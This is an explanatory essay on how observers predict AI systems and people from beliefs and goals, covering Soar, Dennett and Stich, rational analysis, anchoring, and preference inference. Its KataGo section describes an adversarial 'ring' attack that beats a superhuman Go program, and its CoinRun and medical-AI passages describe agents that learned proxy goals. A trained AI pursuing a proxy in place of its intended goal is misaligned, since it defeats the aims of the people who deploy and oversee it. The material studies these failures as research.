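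Soar learned to recognise and to recall new items by chunking alone, although its designers had to supply the 26 letters at the start.

Soar also had to determine when to retrieve facts about the world. A rule with no conditions would retrieve its fact all the time, and thousands of such rules would flood Soar with irrelevant facts. So Soar learned to tell things apart by their names. If it had stored information about Fred the cat and was then told that Fido was a dog, it first retrieved Fred in response to the name "Fido". It then detected that the third letters differed and made a rule that rejected Fred and retrieved Fido.

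The earlier difficulty returned in another form when Soar learned pairs of words. Soar was taught to answer "bej" when it saw "gaf", but at first it learned a rule that required the letter b, the cue it used to find "bej" in memory. It could therefore give the answer only if it already had the answer's first letter. The solution was to store a partial description of the answer and use that to look the answer up.

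An observer who told Soar that Fido was a dog might be wrong to assume that it then knew this. Soar would know it only if it had rebuilt the fact from things it already had. The observer would also need to know Soar's architecture to predict some of its mistakes. Soar could not inspect the conditions of its own rules, so if it was winding a watch while trying to recall a list of words, it might retrieve "pull knob, then turn knob" along with "gaf" and be unable to tell which came from the list. If it had seen a large ball on one occasion and a green ball on a similar one, it might conclude that it had seen a large green ball.

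Many programs avoid Soar's roundabout way of learning facts by including an instruction that stores a fact directly. Rosenbloom and colleagues were reluctant to add one, partly because a new mechanism can disrupt the existing ones, and partly because a quick repair would have prevented them from finding out what chunking implied. They also suggested that if learning a fact should require understanding it, Soar's method looks more natural and word-for-word storage less so. This is a reasonable defence of Soar as a theory of learning, but in making it they concede that Soar's fixed structure determines which knowledge is easy to acquire, which a knowledge-level description leaves out. They left open how closely Soar's limitations matched those of people.

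### The lemonade seller

Soar's designers could read its rules to find out why it had failed. People explain one another's mistakes without being able to do this, and philosophers disagree about how.

Dennett wrote that when a prediction based on someone's rationality fails, we first look for something they didn't know or some goal we misjudged. We stop treating them as rational only in extreme cases, and then turn to the design stance, which considers how a thing works. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this plainly wrong. His essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011; first published in 1981) gives the example of a neighbour's boy who hands over the wrong change at his lemonade stand. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat his customer out of two cents.

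Dennett took up the example in a reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back 11 cents. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over two more cents, because we assume he believed he had given the right change and wants to be honest. So beliefs and desires still predict a good deal. But Dennett argued that no fully rational set of beliefs fits the mistake itself, since believing that 11 cents was right is inconsistent with the boy's ability to count coins and do simple subtraction. To explain what went wrong, we have to consider how he did the sum.

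Stich and Dennett both make substantial concessions. Stich accepts that as someone's mistakes become stranger and more numerous, we become reluctant to say they have beliefs at all. Dennett accepts that people assume others are rational but also rely on generalisations about human weaknesses. A chess player might say, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." Dennett calls such predictions loose, and says that with rigorous support they would become predictions about design.

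Stich is right that people ordinarily say a man has miscalculated his bank balance without feeling that they have contradicted themselves or stopped talking about his beliefs. But Dennett has the better account of what the description contains. "He isn't very good at sums yet" roughly describes how the boy processes numbers, not what he believes or wants, and an observer can predict from it only that he will make more mistakes. To predict which mistakes, the observer would need to know his method. A child who has not learned to borrow, for example, may get 22 − 3 wrong but 25 − 12 right.

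Their deeper disagreement is about what standard people use when they ascribe beliefs. Dennett thinks people start by assuming ideal rationality and correct that assumption where necessary. He was wary of building mistakes into the theory, and compared this to adding a rule that a game of chess is legal as long as it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Stich thinks we use ourselves as the standard. We imagine being in the other person's position, and because we know that we make slips in arithmetic, we find it easy to ascribe one to the boy.

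Stich supports this with two invented factory workers. Oscar has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. His data logically imply an equation that every competent safety engineer knows is a danger sign, but the theorem needed to derive it will not be proved until six months after the factory blows up. Nobody would blame him for missing it. Otto only has to memorise a few instructions, such as ordering an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. If he says that he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that evacuating never occurred to him, we don't believe him, and we look for a hidden motive.

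At the knowledge level the two cases are alike, because each man knew enough to infer the danger. People treat them differently because they can imagine missing what Oscar missed but not what Otto missed. This account seems to describe everyday practice better than Dennett's, and it explains how people can allow for mental limits without a theory of them, by using their own minds as a model. But the method works only when the other system's limits resemble their own. When people can't imagine making a mistake themselves, they tend to assume it has a hidden reason, as they do with Otto.

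### A Go program that missed a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, was far stronger than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

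The attacker placed a small group of stones and let KataGo form a ring around them. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. A competent human would have noticed the danger in time to respond, but KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed very high until it was too late. The method was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

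Describing KataGo as a system that knows how to play Go and wants to win would have led us to predict the opposite result. That description was sensible, since it explained a long record of victories and would have predicted many more. The rules of Go also imply that a surrounded ring is lost, so at the knowledge level KataGo knew that too. But its record came from games against opponents who were trying to play well, and they rarely build large rings of this kind. Like the clock on the mantelpiece, KataGo had not faced the conditions in which it failed.

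Lack of time does not seem to have been the main problem. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move weakened the attack, but the attacker still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million. Imagining oneself in KataGo's place, as Stich says we do with one another, would not have helped either, because this was a mistake like Otto's, one that no good player can imagine making. KataGo also had no hidden motive.

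The internal cause of the error is less certain. One conjecture is that KataGo's neural network judges whether a group is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information would travel round and return to where it started, and the network might count it twice. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it processed the board in small overlapping patches, so this kind of design was an obvious possible cause.

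In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that suspicion by training a player with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. It was vulnerable too, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. They also tested two versions of KataGo, one that its developers had trained on hand-built examples of the attack and one that Tseng's team had trained against a succession of new attackers. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

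Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The retrained programs had evidently learned to handle the particular rings in their training, but not the general rule that any surrounded ring is in danger. It would again have been a mistake to say that KataGo knew about the ring attack.

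## What can be added when knowledge and goals are not enough?

An observer who cannot look inside a system can still take into account how it works. After half an hour, the friend in the restaurant will probably start to wonder whether the woman has forgotten. A knowledge-level description doesn't allow for forgetting, but the friend adds it and keeps the rest of the description.

### Newell's mixed models

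Newell called such descriptions "mixed". People seldom need them at the lower levels of a computer, but the knowledge level leaves out so much that mixing it with the symbol level is sometimes normal practice.

Newell had everyday psychology in mind. People know that others forget. They don't assume that someone who knows a fact has worked out its remote consequences, although they can't tell exactly which ones the person has worked out. They also expect less thinking from someone who is in a hurry or under stress. Newell found these models untidy and their results uneven, but often better than those of models that use only knowledge and goals.

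If a student heard a set of axioms this morning, the pure description implies that she now knows every theorem that follows from them. A mixed description improves on this by implying that she knows the obvious theorems but not the remote ones, which is roughly right. But it is vague about the theorems in between, and an observer can excuse any failure afterwards by saying that she hadn't thought of it yet. Newell thought that observers make these allowances mainly by using their own minds as simulators, as Stich did with the lemonade seller.

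### Parts described as small agents

Newell also counted as mixed any description that divides a system into parts and credits each part with knowledge. Programmers do this when they say that one memory holds certain knowledge and a message carries it to another. Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program of the 1970s, had separate modules for things like grammar and speech sounds, which worked together through a shared working memory called the blackboard. A designer can specify what a module should know before deciding how it will work. Someone analysing the finished program can treat the other modules as that module's environment.

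Dividing a system in this way can change the prediction. Suppose a hospital program has one part that names a disease and another that chooses a drug. The evidence makes disease A slightly more likely than disease B. One drug cures only A, and another works almost as well against either disease. If we describe the program as a single agent that knows all this and wants to cure the patient, we should predict that it will choose the drug that works against both. But if the diagnosing part passes on only the name of the more likely disease, the prescribing part will choose the drug for A.

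Sticklen (1989), in *Problem-solving architecture at the knowledge level*, argued that the knowledge level needed an architecture in order to predict anything. Newell's proposal helped researchers analyse programs in retrospect, but it did little to show how a theory of problem solving could make predictions without going into the details of implementation. Sticklen's "knowledge level architecture" was meant to yield predictions that researchers could verify, provided they could break the agent down into more primitive subagents that cooperate.

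In *On Problems with the Knowledge Level Perspective*, Schreiber, Akkermans and Wielinga (1991) rejected the claims that the knowledge level lacks predictive power and that it cannot represent control. They drew partly on their experience of building knowledge-level models with a method called KADS. They considered Sticklen's extension unnecessary and in part unwanted.

The hospital program supports Sticklen on prediction. But a program's parts and the information they exchange belong to its internal structure, and Newell's agent has none. Dividing the program into parts therefore helps by restoring some of what the knowledge level leaves out. An observer who guessed the wrong division could predict the program's behaviour less accurately than one who made no division.

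Describing a module as an agent that knows and wants things seems to assume the intelligence it should explain. This is an old objection, known as the problem of the homunculus, or little man. If we explain how someone sees by supposing that a small person in their head watches a screen, we still have to explain how the small person sees.

Newell replied that anyone who builds a working system must eventually replace every such description with data structures and processes, and then no little man is left. The parts also become simpler as this goes on. He was more interested in why a description made for intelligent agents should fit something so simple. He answered that the part has narrow goals and a narrow environment, both of which the designer controls. The part that chooses drugs might be just a table that lists a drug for each disease. As long as it receives only the names of diseases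 on its list, it acts as if it knew some pharmacology.

This is a good reply for systems that somebody designed part by part. It is less reassuring for a brain or a trained neural network, where nobody assigned goals to the parts and an observer has to discover whether such parts exist.

### Which telephone number will she remember?

Everyday allowances are vague because they don't follow from anything. We know that people forget, but not what or when. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a way of deriving such facts, which he called rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list its six steps:

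1. State precisely what the goals of the system are.
2. Make a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour under these assumptions.
5. Compare this behaviour with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are off, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson and Milson applied the method to memory in 1989. The goal is to find information that is useful now. In the environment, the chance that people will need an item again depends on how often, how recently and in what pattern they have met it. The only constraint is that searching takes effort. An ideal memory would therefore start with the items most likely to be needed, and stop when the expected benefit of searching further no longer justifies the effort.

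Suppose, for illustration, that finding the right telephone number is worth 20 units and examining one memory takes effort equal to 1 unit. Examining a memory is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is the right one is more than 1 in 20. For a number that the woman rings every day, the chance is well above this, and the number comes up early in her search. For a number she rang once last year, the chance may be 1 in 1,000, so she gives up before she gets to it.

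The model correctly predicted that people recall things faster and more accurately when they have encountered them often and recently. It also predicted the effects of spacing out practice. At the knowledge level, the woman simply knows both numbers. Adding one small assumption about processing greatly improves the prediction, because the observer can now tell which number she will fail to produce. This prediction relies mostly on her past encounters with the two numbers, which somebody could have recorded without examining her memory.

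Rational analysis adds less where computational limits are tighter. Lieder and Griffiths point out that these limits matter much more in working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, than in long-term memory. Newell's own example of a poor prediction concerns a number that someone has just looked up, which is held in working memory. The sixth step of rational analysis also allows an analyst to keep changing the goal or the environment until the predictions fit. For example, rational analysts have explained the gambler's fallacy by differences between the laboratory and the world to which people's thinking has adapted. That explanation may well be true, but it is convincing only if someone has studied that world separately.

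### The best program a machine can run

For some tasks, it is wrong to assume that thinking takes little time or computation. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, so under tournament rules it would lose on time. Its designers would have specified the best moves without accounting for the computation needed to find them.

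In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that takes the machine into account. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of all programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments it may face, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

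l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M,

that is, whichever of the machine's possible programs has the highest expected value. The formula needs no separate term for thinking time, because the environment goes on changing while the program runs and a late answer earns less.

Russell and Subramanian's chess example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Most of these don't play chess, but at least one of those that do must have the best expected results against a given set of grandmasters under tournament rules. So some program always meets this standard, whereas no real agent could meet the standard of logical closure. They did not identify the best program.

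They did find the best programs for some much simpler machines. One model represents an automatic mail sorter, which has to read the address on a letter before the next letter arrives. The machine runs a few fixed procedures one after another, and when time runs out it acts on the best answer it has. In their numerical example, a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and gives answers of quality 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds.

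One program runs the quick procedure and then the medium one, finishing after 7 seconds. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the quick answer is ready, and a 30% chance of falling later. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same arithmetic gives the values of the other programs.

| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| Quick procedure only | 0.16 |
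| Medium procedure only | 0.25 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 |

An observer who knew only that the machine's goal was to give good answers would expect it to use the slow procedure. That would be correct if the machine always had ten seconds, because when the deadline is known, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, the slow procedure is a mistake, and two programs tie for best. They behave differently: if the deadline falls at the fourth second, one has a poor answer and the other has none. Ties left gaps in Newell's principle, and they can remain even when the observer knows the speed and quality of every procedure.

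### Putting a price on thinking

Lieder and Griffiths adapt this idea to people, under the name resource-rational analysis. Instead of a whole program, they usually consider the strategy that someone uses for one decision or judgement. The resource-rational strategy h* is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }, over all h in H_B.

H_B is the set of strategies that a brain B can carry out. The first term is the expected value of the resulting decision. The second is the expected cost of reaching it, which depends on how long the strategy takes (t_h), how much of the brain's capacity it uses (ρ), and what that capacity would be worth for other purposes (λ). Both expectations depend on the environment and on what the person knows at the start.

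Suppose people choose repeatedly between two buttons, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30% of the time. Someone who knew this and wanted payoffs would always press the better button. People often press it only about 70% of the time, which lowers their success rate from 70% to 58%. To explain this, Vul and colleagues (2014) proposed that a person imagines one outcome and presses whichever button wins in it. They calculated that this is the best use of time when pressing the button takes no more than three times as long as imagining an outcome. When more is at stake, it is worth imagining more outcomes before choosing. Going with the majority of three imagined outcomes would raise the share of better choices from 70% to about 78%. Experiments have found a shift in this direction as the money on offer increases.

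Finding the best strategy under this formula also takes computing, and may be harder than the decision the strategy is supposed to help with. Russell and Subramanian had already made this point about agents that work out the best way to think before each decision. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij had argued that exact solutions to the problems people are assumed to solve are often intractable, meaning that the computing they need grows far faster than the size of the problem. Lieder and Griffiths accept this as a reason to account for the resources that thinking uses. But doing so gives the theorist another optimisation problem, which may also be intractable.

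They answer that evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly solved this problem already and left people with simple rules, so people don't solve it when they decide. Doyle had earlier distinguished making the best choice from calculating that it is the best. For example, a traveller who copies a better-informed companion may make the best choice without thinking about it.

This shows that the agent doesn't have to do the calculation, but it doesn't establish that anything else has done it. Evolution and learning are also searches, and if no practical search can be relied on to find the best strategy, they can't be either. Lieder and Griffiths concede much of this. They expect people to be adapted to the environment only as far as experience has revealed it, perhaps by using further rules of thumb to choose between rules of thumb, and they write that it is too early to know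 how resource-rational people are. They present the approach as a method for producing exact hypotheses, which seems the right way to treat it.

To predict what a person will do, an observer still has to calculate the best strategy, and can't rely on evolution to do it for them. A computer can do it for small tasks. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but their individual planning steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. An observer using the theory would have predicted people's overall performance nearly correctly, but would have been wrong about their next step almost half the time.

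A better result came from a game in which people choose between bets. They know how likely each outcome is, but must click to uncover what each bet would pay. A computer search for the resource-rational strategy found one that nobody had described. When one outcome is much likelier than the rest and the stakes are low, the player should look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this strategy specifically in the kinds of problem where it is best. The prediction came before the observation, which is not true of most allowances for human weakness.

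### Estimates that stay too near the start

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, even though the number was unrelated to the answer. This effect is called anchoring, and a common explanation is that people start from the number they saw and don't move far enough away from it.

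Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suggest that stopping short may be sensible. In their model a person begins at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the estimate. If the change makes the estimate more plausible, the person accepts it. If it makes the estimate less plausible, the person accepts it only some of the time. With enough steps the anchor ceases to matter. But every step takes time, so the best number of steps is

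t* = argmin E[error after t steps + γt],

where γ is the cost of one step. The average bias that remains after t steps is at most (a − x)r^t, where a is the anchor, x is the correct value and r is a number below 1, so that each step removes a fixed fraction of the bias.

Suppose someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest starts from 100°C, while what she knows about altitude and air pressure supports an answer of 68°C. Each step of adjustment halves the remaining bias and counts as much as 3 degrees of error. If we assume for simplicity that bias is the only source of error, the totals are as follows.

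| Steps | Estimate | Error | Cost of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100°C | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 84°C | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 76°C | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 72°C | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 70°C | 2 | 12 | 14 |

She should stop after three steps and answer 72°C, which is still 4 degrees too close to her starting point. A fourth step would remove only 2 degrees of error, and each step counts as much as 3 degrees of error. If she were in a hurry and each step counted as much as 6, she should stop after two and answer 76°C. She can't know in advance how far off she is, so in the model she takes the number of steps that suits typical questions instead of adjusting it for each one. An anchor twice as far from the correct answer therefore leaves twice the bias.

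Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment in which some people had to keep eight letters in mind while they made estimates. Those people moved 72% of the way from their starting point to the correct value, and the others moved 101%. The model gave 83% and 102%. To get these figures, however, the researchers estimated the penalty for each step separately for each group, from the same answers that the model was meant to explain, and nobody had measured these penalties in any other way. The estimated penalty for a step was 4.58% of the penalty for error with the letters and 0.003% without them, about 1,500 times less.

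An analyst who can freely choose how much effort thinking takes can explain almost any shortfall by saying it took too much. Shah's utility function has the same problem, with desire in place of effort. The fit still has some value, because a single pair of effort values had to serve for seven questions, and the model accounted for 93% of the variation between questions in the effect of the letters. But the finding that memorising letters makes thinking more effortful was an input taken from the data, not a prediction of the model.

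Suppes's remedy of keeping the same numbers from one choice to the next works here too. The researchers fitted the step size and time cost to one experiment and applied them unchanged to another, in which business students estimated the date of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe (AD 451). The experimenter first added 400 to the last three digits of each student's telephone number and asked whether the defeat came before or after the resulting year. The students' average estimates rose steadily with this anchor, as the model predicted, but its prediction for the highest anchor was too extreme.

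An even better method is for the experimenter to set how much people lose by taking longer. In some studies of perception, people watch moving dots, judge which way most of them are going, and earn points for correct answers over a limited period. A theorist can use the rate of earning to calculate exactly when they should stop watching. People watch for longer than this, which is evidence against the claim that they use their time in the best way. The result also shows that the theory can fail when theorists can't adjust the losses to fit people's behaviour.

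Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, varied the penalties for time and error. Twenty-four people saw when a passenger had reached a bus stop and predicted when he would get on a bus. They could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent, for each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others they faced both penalties or neither. The table shows how far they moved from their starting guess, as a share of the distance from that guess to the correct answer.

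| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

As the model predicts, people moved further from their starting guesses when the penalty for errors was high, and less far when the penalty for time was high. The differences mean more than the percentages, because the experimenters drew each departure time at random and even a perfect reasoner could not have predicted it exactly. The experimenters also had to infer the starting guesses from the answers. In a second experiment they supplied the anchors by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. Later anchors made predictions about two minutes later on average, and both penalties again had the expected effects.

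Most people would have guessed these directions without a formula, since anyone takes more care when mistakes carry a larger penalty. The model's more distinctive prediction is that the number of steps changes gradually as the penalty changes. The experiments used only two penalties for time and two for error, so they could not distinguish this from the view that people have just a fast way of estimating and a slow one. At a time penalty of 15 points a second, the model predicts an intermediate adjustment, while on the other view each person would still make either the small adjustment or the large one.

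## Can past behaviour show which beliefs and goals will govern new situations?

In the bus-stop experiment, the researchers set the penalties for time and error, so they knew what people were trying to do. Outside a laboratory, an observer usually has to infer an agent's goals and beliefs from its past behaviour, then use them to predict what it will do next. Dietterich's three accounts of Garfield's raid on the refrigerator showed that more than one set of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour. In some cases, further observation cannot distinguish between them.

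### A goal and a way of pursuing it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains an agent's behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, or rule for acting in every situation. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including biases and mistakes. A pair of p and R fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

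Suppose the woman with the restaurant appointment takes the bus whenever it is running and a taxi whenever it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann's method, which works for any policy, gives three pairs that fit her choices perfectly.

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the bus if it is running and a taxi if not, whatever she wants | Nothing: every action is worth 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | What she does is worth 1, anything else 0 |
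| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | What she does is worth −1, anything else 0 |

The first account is that she acts from habit. The second is that she is fully rational, with a reward function that, like Shah's, can fit any behaviour. The third is that she always takes the action she likes least. All three imply the same journeys every day, so watching her travel for another year would not help us choose between them.

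The sensible account is that she wants to arrive on time and plans fairly well. But the same behaviour could also be explained by her wanting to miss the dinner and always planning as though she wanted the opposite.

Nobody would believe this account, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject it for being more complex than the sensible one. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns that program into one that produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table takes only a few lines to build from the policy, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

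A sensible account has to contain more, because it must separate what the person wanted from what she did by mistake and state how large each mistake was. In one experiment, irrelevant digits affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, so a full account would have to include the size of both effects. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the three strange pairs over the sensible one. It also could not distinguish the sensible pair from its double, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length.

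Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and support this by pointing out how much people's judgements of rationality vary. Their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, but the reversed pair is a problem in any language that can express "the opposite of" briefly.

The observer already knows the agent's whole policy and can predict every action as long as the agent stays the same. The result matters when somebody wants to help the agent or when the agent's planning changes. If the woman gets a better travel app, the sensible account implies that she will be late less often, but an observer who had settled on the reversed account might expect her to miss more dinners.

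People judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. If Stich is right that we use our own minds as a standard, that would be one source of these assumptions. The assumptions may be poor guides to a system very unlike a person.

### Two beliefs about blood pressure

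*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even if we set this problem aside by assuming that the agent is rational and that we know its goal, the agent's beliefs can still leave its next decision open.

They represent these beliefs as a world model, a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from other variables and hidden factors. The agent takes the decision that is best according to its world model. They call the agent *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, the model gives the true probabilities of everything the observer records. The observer wants to predict what the agent will do after part of the environment changes.

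The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would not be the best choice under any world model that fits the record. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two options.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and aims for as many recoveries as possible. Patients' blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Each patient also belongs to one of five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. The AI now has to treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work on each type under normal conditions, and which work according to each of two possible world models once the second drug has fixed the pressure.

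| Type | Normal pressure | What normally works | Fixed pressure, model A | Fixed pressure, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | level 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
| II | level 0 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| III | level 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| IV | level 1 | both | both | both |
| V | level 0 | neither | only 1 | only 0 |
| Success of 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Success of 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

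Models A and B make the same predictions about everything that normally happens, so no amount of data from ordinary patients can show which one the AI has. For the new patients, it will choose treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B.

The obvious prediction is treatment 1. It works better overall, and it always works on patients whose pressure is naturally at level 1, while treatment 0 works on half of them. But these patients are all of type I or type IV. The second drug also puts types II, III and V at level 1, and nobody has seen how those types respond at that level.

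Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when something fixes a variable in this way. With two treatments and no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

P₁(level 1 and recovery) + P₀(level 1 and no recovery) > 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under each treatment in the original environment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. To rule out treatment 1, the observer swaps the treatments, and the sum is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. Subtracting 1 from each sum gives the worst case. The AI may expect treatment 1 to have a success rate as much as 0.4 lower than treatment 0's, or as much as 0.8 higher.

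The condition is hard to meet. Only 40% of patients normally have level 1 pressure, so neither term can exceed 0.4 and the sum cannot exceed 0.8. Even if treatment 1 had cured every such patient and treatment 0 none, the observer could not have ruled out treatment 0. When the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition can be met only if more than half the patients in the record already have the pressure level that the drug will impose.

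Theorem 2 covers an agent grounded in several environments. Suppose the new situation will fix both blood pressure and diet, and the observer has also seen the AI's results in a trial that fixed diet alone. The observer can work out limits from each environment and combine the tightest ones, which may rule out a decision that the limits from either environment alone would not.

Theorem 3 covers a change of unknown form. If the AI learns that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital but not how, no record of its past decisions can rule out anything. Knowing something about the new patients narrows the possibilities. If 90% of them have level 1 pressure, for example, the AI may expect treatment 1 to do worse by at most about 0.55, but this limit doesn't rule out either treatment.

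These are limits on what an observer can be certain of. The theorems include every world model that fits the record, without weighting them by how likely they are. Someone who had reason to think that types II, III and V would respond much like the others could still bet on treatment 1. That bet would rest on a judgement about the AI's inductive bias, which is how it generalises. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about structure, such as the absence of certain hidden common causes, can tighten the limits.

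### Rough rationality and proxy goals

Real agents may not always choose the option they consider best. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with a threshold, λ. The agent reliably rejects a decision only if another is better by more than λ, so the worst-case difference must exceed λ, rather than 0, to rule out a decision. Suppose a different record showed that the AI expects treatment 1 to do better by at least 0.05. If λ were 0.1, the AI might still choose treatment 0.

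The AI's beliefs about the original environment may also be slightly wrong. When Bellot and colleagues allowed its probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the worst cases in the medical example worsened from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88.

A proxy goal does more damage. The AI may have learned to maximise its own measure of how a disease is progressing instead of the recoveries the observer records. If no assumption connects the two, the record does not limit the AI's choice at all. Suppose instead that the AI's measure shows a recovery in at least 90% of the cases where the record shows one. The worst cases are then −0.64 and −0.82. Raising the 90% to 100% would improve the first figure only to −0.6, because the assumption doesn't cover what the AI's measure shows when the treatment fails.

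### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that produced a proxy goal in a simple video game called CoinRun. In the game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play the game and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

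The trained agent reliably reached the coin. An observer would have said that it wanted the coin and knew how to get it, and this explanation would have fitted every training level. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels. Its behaviour in training had fitted two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, and the observer had no reason to think of the second.

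"Reaching the end" was ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which fits moving right but not heading for the wall.

In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. ID3 had to make a similar choice between colour and size.

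Counting successes can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent, which the researchers used to check how often an agent would get the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's successes therefore don't show that it wanted the coin, even some of the time, because the small difference could have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

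Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training greatly reduced the failure, even when they placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then handled coins anywhere in a level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the true goal and the proxy lead to the same behaviour from levels where they lead to different behaviour. The risk is greatest when almost all training levels are of the first kind and almost all later levels are of the second. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its largest shortfall on any level instead of its average shortfall. This makes sense because an agent that pursues the proxy may lose little on average while doing very badly on the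 few levels that distinguish the goals. But the training set has to contain some of those levels, or the training process has to be able to generate them.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that knowing how a system would behave in every possible situation would not answer every question about it. Block imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and replies with its second sentence. After the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

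Block held that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

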